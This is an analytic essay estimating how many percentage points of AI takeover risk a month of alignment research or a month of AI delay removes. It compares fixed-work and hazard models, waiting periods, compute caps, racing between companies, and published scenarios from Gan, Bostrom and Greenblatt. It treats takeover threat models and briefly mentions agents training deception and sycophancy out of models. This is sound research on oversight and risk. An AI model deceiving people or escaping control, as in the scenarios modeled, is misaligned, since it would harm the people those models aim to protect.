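Engineers use the same formula for the chance that a part breaks, with the load on the part in place of one date and its strength in place of the other. They can measure both widths. For strength, they can break a few hundred parts and see how much the results vary. Alignment will be finished at most once, so a standard deviation of four years describes somebody's uncertainty about the date rather than measurable variation. The Global Priorities Project says explicitly that its distribution for problems of unknown difficulty is a subjective prior. Two people with different evidence can reasonably choose different widths, and so get different estimates of how much risk a month removes.

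Not knowing how productive safety research is makes regulation more expensive. In Gan's model, a regulator who wants to limit both the monthly risk and the delay to AI has to plan for the lowest productivity it can't rule out. One policy, at the lowest productivity where it can meet both limits, costs customers 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that productivity was at the level of Gan's central case, it could use a policy that costs them 4.1 percent.

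New evidence usually shifts the mean as well as reducing s, so its effect can't be found just by moving up the first table in this section to a smaller s. Suppose that, in the illustrative example with independent dates, someone learns exactly when the AI will arrive. The standard deviation of the gap then falls from 5 years to 4. If the AI will arrive in 5 years, as expected, a month becomes worth 0.63 points. If it will arrive in 8 years, the two average dates coincide and a month is worth 0.83 points. If it will arrive in 2 years, the research is probably far too late and a month is worth 0.27 points.

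These values average 0.56 points over all the possible dates, exactly the estimate before the discovery. The two must match because the gain is linear in the probabilities and today's forecast is the average of the forecasts people might hold after learning more. Anyone who expects to raise the estimate next year should therefore raise it now. Learning more does give people a chance to act differently, for instance by moving money to research that could be ready in two years.

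Recent timeline forecasts have changed in both date and confidence. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved about a year and a half earlier. In the next update the dates hardly moved, but the AI Futures Project felt "somewhat more confident" because its model and evidence had improved. In the illustrative example, moving the average arrival date a year and a half earlier lowers the value of a month from 0.56 to 0.44 points. Cutting the arrival forecast's standard deviation from 3 years to 2.5 raises the value only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.58.

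More data can widen a forecast. When a reader asked whether a year of new evidence should reduce the uncertainty about automated coding, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, "but also it could easily go up". If progress looks slower than expected, the remaining probability spreads over more years, partly because computing power and research staff are expected to grow more slowly later.

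Evidence about difficulty is harder to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models someone who doesn't know which approaches to a problem can work, or how hard the problem is. A lack of success could mean that the approach can't work or that the problem needs more time. The solver therefore sometimes returns to an approach after abandoning it, which would never happen if the difficulty were known. Two years of failed alignment research might likewise discredit the methods people tried while giving little evidence of how far away the solution is.

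The wider the original distribution, the more a period without success should delay the expected finishing date. Suppose the median is 8 years and two years pass without success, which researchers would have recognized. With a log-width of 0.8, the median time still needed falls by 1.7 years, to 6.3. With a log-width of 2, it rises to 13 years, because the failure has ruled out much of the chance that the problem was easy.

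## From a month of research to an earlier finishing date

The figures so far are for research that finishes a month sooner. A month of research done now rarely moves the finishing date that far, because researchers will probably be working much faster by the time they finish and might then do a month of today's work in only a few days.

Write p(t) for the field's pace, the amount of work it completes per month at time t. If the whole job takes an amount of work W, the finishing date D is the date that satisfies:

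∫₀^D p(t) dt = W

Extra work ΔW done now leaves that much less to do at the end, when the field works at pace p(D). The finishing date therefore comes forward by:

ΔD ≈ ΔW / p(D)

If the pace of research doubles every year and the research will finish in four years, the pace at the finish will be 16 times today's. An extra month of work by the entire field at today's pace therefore brings the finish forward by a sixteenth of a month, or about two days. In the illustrative example, where finishing a whole month earlier removes 0.56 points of risk, finishing two days earlier removes about 0.035. In a field of 1,000 equally productive researchers, an extra month of one person's work brings the finish forward by less than three minutes.

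A lasting improvement in pace does better. If the field works 1 percent faster throughout the four years, the extra work adds up to 2.6 months at today's pace, which saves 0.16 months, or about five days. (With no growth in pace, working 1 percent faster for four years would save about half a month.)

| Research finishes in | Month of today's work, pace doubles every two years | Month of today's work, pace doubles yearly | 1% faster throughout, pace doubles yearly |
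|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22 days | 15 days | 2.6 days |
| 2 years | 15 days | 8 days | 4.0 days |
| 4 years | 8 days | 2 days | 4.9 days |
| 8 years | 2 days | 3 hours | 5.2 days |

The last column levels off because, at this rate of growth, a field that works 1 percent faster is only about five days ahead of where it would have been.

Some contributions bring the finishing date forward by a full month. If a research direction grows because its early results attract students, whose results attract more students, then founding it a month earlier brings every later stage forward by a month, including the fast work at the end. But if the direction grows only when funders take an interest or when AI models become good enough to study, the early start adds only a month of small-scale work, and the two-day estimate applies.

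Since nobody knows the finishing date, the calculation has to average the saving over all the dates when the race might be close. In the illustrative example, those dates center on about six years from now. If the pace doubles yearly, a month of today's work saves only half a day by then. The average saving is higher, about a day and a half, because a month of work saves much more if the race is close early. Half of the benefit comes from races in the next three years. Research done now therefore helps mainly if AI arrives soon and alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

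### Steps that must follow one another

Dividing by the pace treats all work as interchangeable, but some steps can't start until others are complete. Saving time brings the finishing date forward only if the time is saved on the longest chain of dependent steps. Suppose a new theory takes three years, a training method based on it takes two more, and testing the method takes one. Meanwhile, a separate team needs four years to build tools for reading a model's internals. The research finishes in six years. Saving a year on the theory would reduce that to five, but it would still take six if the year were saved on the tools.

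People rarely know for certain which chain will take the longest. If one chain is expected to take eight years and another six, each with a standard deviation of two years, the second has a 24 percent chance of taking longer than the first. Saving a month on the second chain therefore makes the finish about a quarter of a month earlier on average.

Alignment researchers have argued online about how much of their work has to happen in sequence. One side uses a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 form four 25-year pieces that extra staff can't shorten. If AI is 26 years away, a project that completes all 900 divisible years but brings AI two years closer does more harm than good, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces. On this view, studying how current models behave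 is easy to divide among many people, but finding the right concepts is not, and might even take a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-finished theory and see what their teachers missed.

Critics replied that the examples came mostly from mathematics and that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, citing the speed of technological progress in wartime. The other side answered that alignment isn't engineering yet, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Critics also argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which work belongs on the long chain, so researchers who try to concentrate on it may choose badly. They added that a complete theory may be unnecessary if rough methods can align each generation of AI well enough for it to help with the next.

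The toy model correctly shows that 900 person-years of the wrong work can't make up for two lost years. But its 25-year pieces are invented, and it assumes that thinking can't go any faster. AI may speed up thinking in a way that hiring can't. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI has made researchers at Anthropic perhaps ten times more productive. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. If alignment researchers got the same benefit, a 25-year piece of pure thought would take two and a half years, though a test that has to run for a year would still take a year.

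### How far AI speeds up alignment research

The estimate of ten comes from research on making AI more capable. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4 times.

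Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

Cotra takes three steps to get from a doubling of progress to a tenfold gain in productivity. Capabilities depend on the computing power used in training and the quality of the algorithms. If the algorithms account for the whole doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor must have become four to nine times as productive. Finally, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about tenfold. Cotra considers this very uncertain, but Anthropic's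 staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

The same increase in labor could speed up alignment research more than this, because much of it needs less computing power. If progress grew with labor to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5, a tenfold increase in labor would speed it up 6.3 times instead of 3.2. That assumes AI is as good at alignment research as it is at capability research.

AI agents are already very good at some alignment research problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, out of a model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and then improved it using scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods greatly reduced the faults, worked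 on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, and transferred to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from didn't help.

The researchers had at most eight hours each, so the experiment doesn't compare the agents with a human team that has months. It also leaves out the problems that are hardest to check. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly because the people judging an AI's work could miss its mistakes on other problems. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people can delegate tasks with a numerical score even to an AI they don't trust, but must still decide which scores are worth improving. People would also have to judge whether a technique will keep working on smarter models, which is hard to turn into a score.

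The work that AI can't do limits the overall speedup. Suppose AI does 70 percent of alignment work ten times faster and doesn't help with the other 30 percent, and that none of the work overlaps. The field as a whole then moves 2.7 times faster. If AI did its share instantly, the speedup would still be only 3.3 times.

This affects which work is worth doing now. If AI will soon speed up the development of training methods tenfold, a month spent developing one today saves about three days. A month spent working out what to measure could save the full month, if people will still do that work at today's speed and it is on the longest chain of dependent tasks.

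Preparing for faster research may be even better. With the pace doubling yearly and four years to go, more than half of the remaining work happens in the final year. Making the field 1 percent faster during that year saves 2.6 days, which is more than an extra month of work by the entire field today would save. frmsaul wants the safety community to build more benchmarks for AI safety research, so that models improve at it as quickly as at capability research. If such benchmarks raise the later pace even slightly, they could be worth more than most of the research that people could do in the time it takes to build them.

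### What a training delay does to the arrival date

A delay to one step of AI development must also be converted before it goes into the formula. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress gives very different results for different kinds of delay. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, has the smallest effect.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. Lifland modeled both. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how long such a period would delay superintelligence (ASI). For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate the effect of capping capability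 research at 15 percent of companies' computing power, starting in January 2027.

| Policy | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI surpasses top experts | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
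| 60- to 90-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI surpasses top experts | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capability computing | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

During the pretraining delay, researchers keep finding better algorithms, which they can use as soon as the training run starts. But they go without the new model's help for six weeks. If that help would have made them 6 percent faster, they lose about two and a half days.

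A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects build up. Researchers always work with an assistant that is slightly out of date, which makes the next model late, and that model then has to wait as well. A simplified calculation shows how much this adds. Suppose the pace of AI research depends only on the best model that researchers are allowed to use. If the wait is L and the pace without it would rise by a factor R before the milestone, the delay is approximately:

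delay ≈ L × ln R

This follows from comparing the two paces at the same level of capability. Without the wait, research at capability x goes at pace v(x). The wait means researchers use a model that is behind by about L·v, which lowers their pace by a fraction L·v′(x), where v′ is the increase in pace per unit of capability. A small step dx that takes dx/v without the wait then takes longer by L·v′·dx/v. Adding up the extra time over all the steps gives L times the increase in ln v.

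If research is going to speed up threefold, a 60-day wait costs 66 days. If it is going to speed up eightfold, the same wait costs 125 days, almost exactly what Gould and Bostock found. The delay grows for later milestones because the pace has risen further by then. (The formula is only good for waits during which the pace changes little, and it counts only acceleration that comes from using newer models.)

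Even so, a two-month wait would delay AI by much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped a slowdown would provide. Gould and Bostock explain that this is because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Under the simplified formula with an eightfold speedup, delaying AI by a year would take a wait of about six months. Lifland also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A rule that covered only large jumps in capability would produce a shorter delay.

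Two members of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), compare a cap on computing power with a waiting period in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They find the cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period come over the longer term.

All of these estimates use models from the same group or its members, so the agreement between Lifland and Gould and Bostock isn't independent confirmation. The contrast between the policies seems more reliable than the exact figures, because it comes from whether the rest of the research can continue at full speed.

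### When alignment work speeds up AI

Alignment research can itself bring dangerous AI closer, for instance by making models more useful or training methods more efficient. If a project brings the finishing date forward by δ_D and the arrival date forward by δ_A, the gap shrinks by only the difference:

net gain ≈ (δ_D − δ_A) × density of the gap at zero

A project that brings the finish of alignment research ten days closer and AI four days closer is worth as much as one that saves six days with no side effects. If a project brings AI closer by more days than it brings the finish closer, it raises the risk.

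Researchers sometimes defend such projects by pointing out that they help alignment more than capabilities. This defense works only if it compares how many days each date moves. Suppose a new method saves alignment researchers a month of today's work and capability researchers a week. Both fields have four years to go, and by the end alignment research will be 16 times faster and capability research four times faster. The finishing date then comes forward by 1.9 days and the arrival date by 1.75, so the fourfold advantage in work saved almost disappears.

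The side effect can also be smaller than it looks. One argument is that making AI a year more advanced today brings dangerous AI only half a year closer, because investment, chip production and the training of new staff can't speed up as much. Safety researchers then lose a year with weak models and gain half a year with stronger ones, so they break even if they learn twice as much per year from the stronger models. This could justify some work on more useful models, but the half-year figure and the doubled learning rate are both guesses, and the project becomes harmful if either is slightly less favorable.

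The training methods that Chen and colleagues tested largely preserved general capability, so they probably do little to bring AI closer. The automated researchers are a bigger concern, since a company that can use hundreds of them to study deception can also use them to work on coding. Economic modeling suggests that such side effects matter for policy too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that loses little by fixing the safety share of computing power before knowing how productive safety research is, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

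### Delaying AI by a month or finishing a month sooner

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the possibility that alignment research depends on frontier models. If it does, delaying AI by a month is worth less than finishing the research a month sooner, and how much less depends on when the delay happens. In the extreme case, the pace of alignment research depends entirely on how capable AI is. Suppose that pace will be 16 times today's when dangerous AI arrives. Freezing AI progress for a month today postpones all later progress by a month, so researchers gain one month at today's pace. That is worth about two days, because they could do the same work in that time at the final pace. A freeze just before dangerous AI arrives is worth the full month, because researchers gain a month at the final pace. If the pace rises only because more people join the field, a month's delay is worth a full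 month whenever it happens.

The truth is probably in between, which favors slowing down late. But a government that waits for the last month may not recognize when that month has come, and the rules and inspections needed for a slowdown take time to set up.

The value of a delay also depends on who has to wait. A pretraining delay keeps the new model from safety researchers as well as everyone else. Amodei's waiting period forbids only using the model to make future models more capable, so safety researchers could start work with it immediately. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version in which a company could use a new model only for safety testing for at least ten days, perhaps rising to 90. The proposal doesn't also block training of the next model, partly because better algorithms would then pile up for later use,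 the same effect that shrinks the pretraining delay. Under either rule, safety researchers still get later models with some delay, but they get each one before the capability teams do. A month of delay from a waiting period should therefore be worth more than a month from halting training.

Moving computing power can change both dates at once. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4 to 11 percent. The AI arrives later, and safety researchers have nearly three times the share they had before. Gan points out that taking the computing power from customers instead would speed up safety research without changing when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability,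 but it also exposes people for longer to each level of dangerous AI, and the fixed-work model leaves out this longer exposure.

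## Models in which research lowers risk gradually

Gradual models don't assume a date when the research is finished, so unfinished research still helps. They also include the danger people face while they wait. The most detailed models of this kind are in Gan's two papers from late 2026, which both take their main numbers from the same worked example.

### The example behind the numbers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that outside assessors estimate how much existential risk each leading AI company is running, and that the government cap it. The group supposed, "for the sake of example", that at full speed the takeoff period lasts a year and a half and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In this example, the cap lowers that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. With three leading companies, this works out at roughly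 1 percent risk per company per month.

These figures are judgments. The group doesn't derive the 75 or the 40 from a model, and it says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan's calculations show what follows if the figures are right.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan's model follows AI from the Automated Coder, where capability F is 0, to AI that surpasses top experts, where F is 1. The hazard at any moment is:

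λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It adds risk every month that people spend at that level. The second term is the *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It adds risk with each gain in capability, and the amount doesn't depend on how quickly the gain is made. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. Increasing S by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves them.

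Slowing down therefore lets the companies reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes people to the models at that level for longer.

In Gan's model, AI speeds up its own development, so capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only 3 more to cover the rest. Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those last 3 months, and that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed. The hazard rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, which would give about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted one month. The model includes no danger after the end of this period.

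### Fitting the safety yield

The *safety yield* is how much a month of safety research adds to S when the companies devote their usual 5 percent of computing power to it. Gan finds it by treating the drop from 75 to 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. Safety research continues at its usual rate during the pause, and AI development then follows the path it would have taken without the pause, a year later.

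A 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk is 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, because the first model is in use for another year. So the yield σ has to satisfy:

1.386 × e^(−12σ) + 0.018 = 0.511

This gives σ = 0.086 per month. One month of research multiplies all later hazard by e^(−0.086), or 0.917, which removes 8.3 percent of it. Eight months of research halve it. Putting all of a company's chips into safety research speeds up learning only 2.7 times, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns.

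Equating the risk cap with a year's pause is the weakest step. The AI Futures Project expects the cap to work partly by giving companies a reason to withdraw a model they caught misbehaving, choose safer but more expensive designs, and monitor their AI more closely. If extra time for research accounts for only half of the 35-point drop, the same equation gives a yield of 0.042, about half as much.

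### What an extra month of research removes

Neither paper calculates the value of finishing an extra month of research without delaying AI, but it is easy to calculate from the safety yield. Suppose the takeoff period begins with one extra month of safety knowledge and then proceeds at the same speed. Every later hazard is 0.917 times what it would have been. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.272, which lowers the risk by **3.0 percentage points**, from 75 to 72.0 percent.

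Put another way, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.25 to 0.25^0.917, which is 0.280. The same formula works for any starting risk.

| Risk at full speed | Removed by one extra month of knowledge |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 points |
| 75% | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 2.9 points |
| 25% | 1.8 points |
| 10% | 0.8 points |
| 5% | 0.4 points |

The gain is largest at a risk of about 63 percent, where the cumulative hazard is 1. At higher risks, the remaining hazard is still enough to cause a catastrophe in most cases. Research in this model removes a fixed fraction of the hazard, so it removes less at lower risks. If it removed a fixed amount instead, the gain in percentage points would be larger at lower risks.

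People disagree about which row applies. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent for similar outcomes. The risk in the model should be higher than these figures because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. Gan therefore uses 25 percent as a cautious lower case, in which a month of research lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points.

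Other assumptions matter about as much. At a 75 percent risk, halving the yield to 0.042 lowers the risk removed by a month of research from 3.0 points to 1.5. If the full yield is right but half of what researchers learn from the first models no longer applies by the end of takeoff, the month removes 1.9 points. These figures are for research at the pace of the takeoff period, so a month of slower work today would remove less.

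### Why a month of delay removes less

Delaying AI by a month also gives researchers an extra month, but the longer exposure to existing models cancels part of the gain. What Gan calls the "value of a month" is the fall of 0.083 in cumulative hazard described earlier, which removes about 2.2 percentage points at a 75 percent risk, or 2.1 at the marginal rate. (The match with the 8.3 percent above is a coincidence. That figure is a fraction of the later hazard, and this one is an amount.)

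The 0.083 is the difference between two effects. Having more safety knowledge at each level removes 0.108, and spending longer at each level adds back about 0.026. Even the first effect is smaller than the gain from having a month's knowledge in place at the start, because a company that slows down evenly reaches the early levels less than a month late, so those levels get less than a month of extra protection.

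The difference between research and delay grows as takeoff proceeds. The next table uses Gan's functions to compare gaining a month's worth of new knowledge at a given date with pausing for a month at that date while safety research continues at its usual rate.

| Date in the 18-month takeoff | Extra month of knowledge | One-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Risk falls 3.0 points | Risk falls 3.0 points |
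| Month 12 | Risk falls 2.7 points | Risk falls 2.2 points |
| Month 15 | Risk falls 2.3 points | Risk falls 0.9 points |
| Month 17 | Risk falls 1.4 points | Risk rises 2.8 points |

At the start, the current model is almost harmless, so pausing adds almost no risk. By month 17, the model in use is very dangerous and less than half of the hazard is still ahead, so new knowledge has little risk left to reduce. Gan finds that a pause starts to do harm at month 15.9.

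The AI Futures Project believes the opposite about timing. It cares most about slowing down late, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment. Gan tests part of this argument with a year-long pause that also shifts computing power from capability research to safety. If the safety yield triples during takeoff and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause moves from the beginning to month 9. Waiting helps only slightly, lowering the risk to 27 percent instead of 30. If only one of these two assumptions holds, starting at or near the beginning is still best.

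The remaining disagreement is about what companies do with a dangerous model during the pause. In Gan's model they keep using it, but under the cap they might have to switch it off. That would remove much of the state hazard and make a late pause far more attractive.

### A common rule and a race

Gan also considers a rule limiting the share of computing power that every company may spend on capability research. If the rule may delay AI by at most 12 months, the best limit is 7.7 percent instead of 50. The takeoff period then lengthens from 18 to 30 months, and the risk falls from 75 to 47 percent, an average of 2.3 percentage points per month of delay.

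Safety research still gets only 5 percent of computing power under this rule, and customers get the rest. Gan finds that the risk falls further, to 15 percent, if companies instead pause for 12 months at the start and move the freed computing power into safety research. That is an average reduction of 5 percentage points per month.

Without a limit on delay, the rule that is best for the companies stretches takeoff to 69 months and leaves a 6 percent risk. The average gain falls to 1.4 percentage points per month because later months of delay remove less hazard. The companies stop delaying when another month would remove 0.25 percent in cumulative hazard, which equals the monthly rate at which they discount future profits.

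When companies race, they stop delaying much earlier. Each of the three bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds for the industry, and a company that slows down alone is less likely to win the market. In Gan's calibration, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it removes 8.3 percent in cumulative hazard, 33 times as much as under the common rule. Most of this threshold comes from the contest for the market. Gan set the strength of that contest so that racing companies would spend exactly half of their computing power on capability research. If one company slows to the pace of the unlimited common rule, its rivals slow only a little, and the risk falls to 57 percent instead of 6 percent.

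Racing can also reduce the value of safety research, since companies can respond to better safety by going faster. Gan considers safety research that is 25 percent more productive than in the main scenario. If the companies did not speed up, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they increase the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent.

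Having the extra month of knowledge at the start gives a worse result, because it makes another month of delay 8.3 percent less valuable at every speed. The companies then no longer have enough reason to hold back. Gan's published sensitivity checks imply that they would speed up until capability research took more than 75 percent of their computing power. The risk would then be between 76 and 79 percent, slightly higher than without the extra research.

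This last result, calculated here, is fragile because it assumes that companies know the hazard precisely and adjust their speed to it, and because it depends on how they are assumed to compete for the market. But it shows that the 3.0-point figure holds only if safety progress doesn't change how fast companies go. A binding speed limit would keep more of the benefit of research.

### When the extra month does little or harm

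The calculations so far assume that research produces protection. If the safety yield is zero, an extra month of research removes no risk, and a month of delay can add risk, because slowing capability research leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard at every level. With zero yield in Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 points. A rule that makes companies do AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because it adds most of its delay late in takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous.

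The one exception is a 12-month pause at the very start, which lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. The companies' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so they later spend less time at the dangerous levels. This result assumes that a step is no more dangerous when companies take it quickly. If rapid jumps are especially dangerous, the stockpiled computing power could raise the risk instead.

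A high yield also reduces the value of the next month, because although each month of research removes a larger fraction of the hazard, there is less hazard left to remove. The next table applies the calculation for an extra month of research to five yields that Gan examines, with the underlying dangers unchanged and companies going at full speed.

| Safety yield per month | Risk at full speed | Removed by one extra month of knowledge |
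|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 86% | 1.8 points |
| 0.086 | 75% | 3.0 points |
| 0.108 | 63% | 4.0 points |
| 0.129 | 51% | 4.4 points |
| 0.172 | 32% | 4.2 points |

Research is most valuable at a yield somewhat above the fitted one, but as the yield rises, delay can start losing value much sooner. If AI development is already as slow as under the unlimited common rule, a 10 percent higher yield reduces the value of another month of delay by a third. At racing speed, the same change reduces it by only 2 percent.

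All of this matters more because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured the yield. Measuring it directly would require comparing how often catastrophes happen with and without a given piece of research. Researchers can measure how much a method reduces bad behavior in current models, but they would still have to guess how that result applies to an AI capable of taking over.

### A simpler learning curve

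Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a much simpler model. After researchers have worked on safety for a time τ, the probability that an advanced AI is safe to deploy is:

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

The risk of catastrophe is e^(−λτ), where λ is a learning rate, not the hazard in Gan's equation. With no research, catastrophe is certain. Each month of research cuts the risk by the same fraction, so it removes fewer percentage points than the month before. The curve assumes that learning continues throughout any delay, and Tan doesn't give λ a value.

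A fixed-work model gives exactly the same curve if the difficulty distribution is exponential and finishing the research late always leads to catastrophe. Someone who sees risk fall along this curve can't tell whether research is making AI steadily safer or whether there is a single solution that researchers might find at any time.

Tan's model differs from Gan's mainly in that research scales down the *probability* of catastrophe instead of the hazard. Suppose that in both models the probability starts at 75 percent and falls to 40 percent after a year. On Tan's curve, λ is then 0.052 per month, and the first month removes 3.8 percentage points and the twelfth 2.2. In Gan's model, with the pause at the start of takeoff, the first month removes 3.0 points, the fourth 3.1 and the twelfth 2.6. The average over the year is therefore a better guide to the first month in Gan's model than in Tan's.

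Tan uses the curve to argue that competitors won't wait for the risk to fall. A catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, so the harm it would do doesn't affect a competitor's choice between deploying first and letting a rival deploy. Under a range of conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", it is therefore rational to deploy even though the expected result is a loss. The argument assumes that the rival would deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. If holding back made the rival slow down as well, waiting would reduce the risk somewhat, and the harm from a catastrophe would again affect the choice.

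### How long waiting is worthwhile

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence launched. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. In the basic model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if the launch goes well. The risk of a fatal launch falls by a constant fraction each year, as in Tan's curve, but the model allows different starting points.

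The next table lists optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50 percent, and adds how many percentage points of risk the first month of waiting removes.

| Yearly fall in risk | First month removes | Best delay | Best delay if people discount the future by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 points | None | 142 years |
| 1% | 0.04 points | None | 29 years |
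| 10% | 0.4 points | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.8 points | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The yearly rates are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range. They show what follows from different values, but they are not evidence of how much risk a month of research removes. The AI Futures Project's drop from 75 to 40 percent in about a year is a relative fall of 47 percent, close to the rate in the fourth row.

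In the third column, the delay is longest when the rate of progress is moderate, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if progress is very slow, and the risk is soon low enough to launch if progress is very fast.

The model also implies a minimum value that a month of research must have for waiting to be worthwhile. With 40 years left to live on average, a person has about a 0.21 percent chance of dying in a given month. Dying before the launch costs that person the long life that would follow, but only if the launch would have succeeded. If P is the current risk of a fatal launch, another month of waiting pays when it lowers P by more than:

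0.21 × (1 − P) − 0.006 percentage points

The small last term is included because people are also alive during the month of waiting. At a risk of 50 percent, the threshold is about 0.1 points per month. This explains why the recommended delay is zero in the second row and 9.4 years in the third. By the end of that delay, the risk has fallen to 19 percent and another month would remove only 0.16 points.

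A 19 percent chance of killing everyone is a high risk to accept, and whether to accept it depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people already alive and leaves future generations for separate work. Anyone who also cares about the people who would never be born after an extinction should be willing to wait even if each month of research removes much less risk.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom lets the rate of safety progress vary over time. Progress is moderate until the AI exists, then very rapid for some weeks or months because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. Progress slows again as they run out of easier problems. In many scenarios, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

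Gan's model supports nearly the opposite advice, partly because it assumes different learning rates but also because it treats the finished AI as already in use during a pause. At the end of Gan's takeoff period, the state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause at that point carries a more than 40 percent chance of catastrophe. In Bostrom's model, an AI that nobody has deployed can't cause a catastrophe, though people may face other new dangers while they wait. How securely developers can contain a finished AI while they study it therefore determines whether the months just before deployment are the most valuable ones for research or the most dangerous ones to prolong.

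## Published figures on one scale

Few people have published a monthly figure for alignment research. Most published estimates give the risk in two or more scenarios, or the value of a year's work or a career, and have to be converted into percentage points per month. Some of the resulting figures measure the effect of faster research, and others measure the effect of AI arriving later. The month may be now or in the middle of takeoff, and the scenarios often differ in more than timing.

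### Lead time and political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five plans by the political will they need. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives the world ten years for heavy safety investment and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months to reduce misalignment, then hands the work over to AI quickly and perhaps roughly. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that otherwise shows little interest, and in Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

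The difference is 68 points over 120 months, or 0.57 points per month. These are months of delay around takeoff, and developers use the delay for safety work.

The reduction probably varies widely from month to month. If every month cut the risk by the same fraction, about 2 percent, the first would remove 1.5 points and the last only 0.14. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, where the lead is a few months at most, so the value of the first few months matters much more for that advice than the ten-year average.

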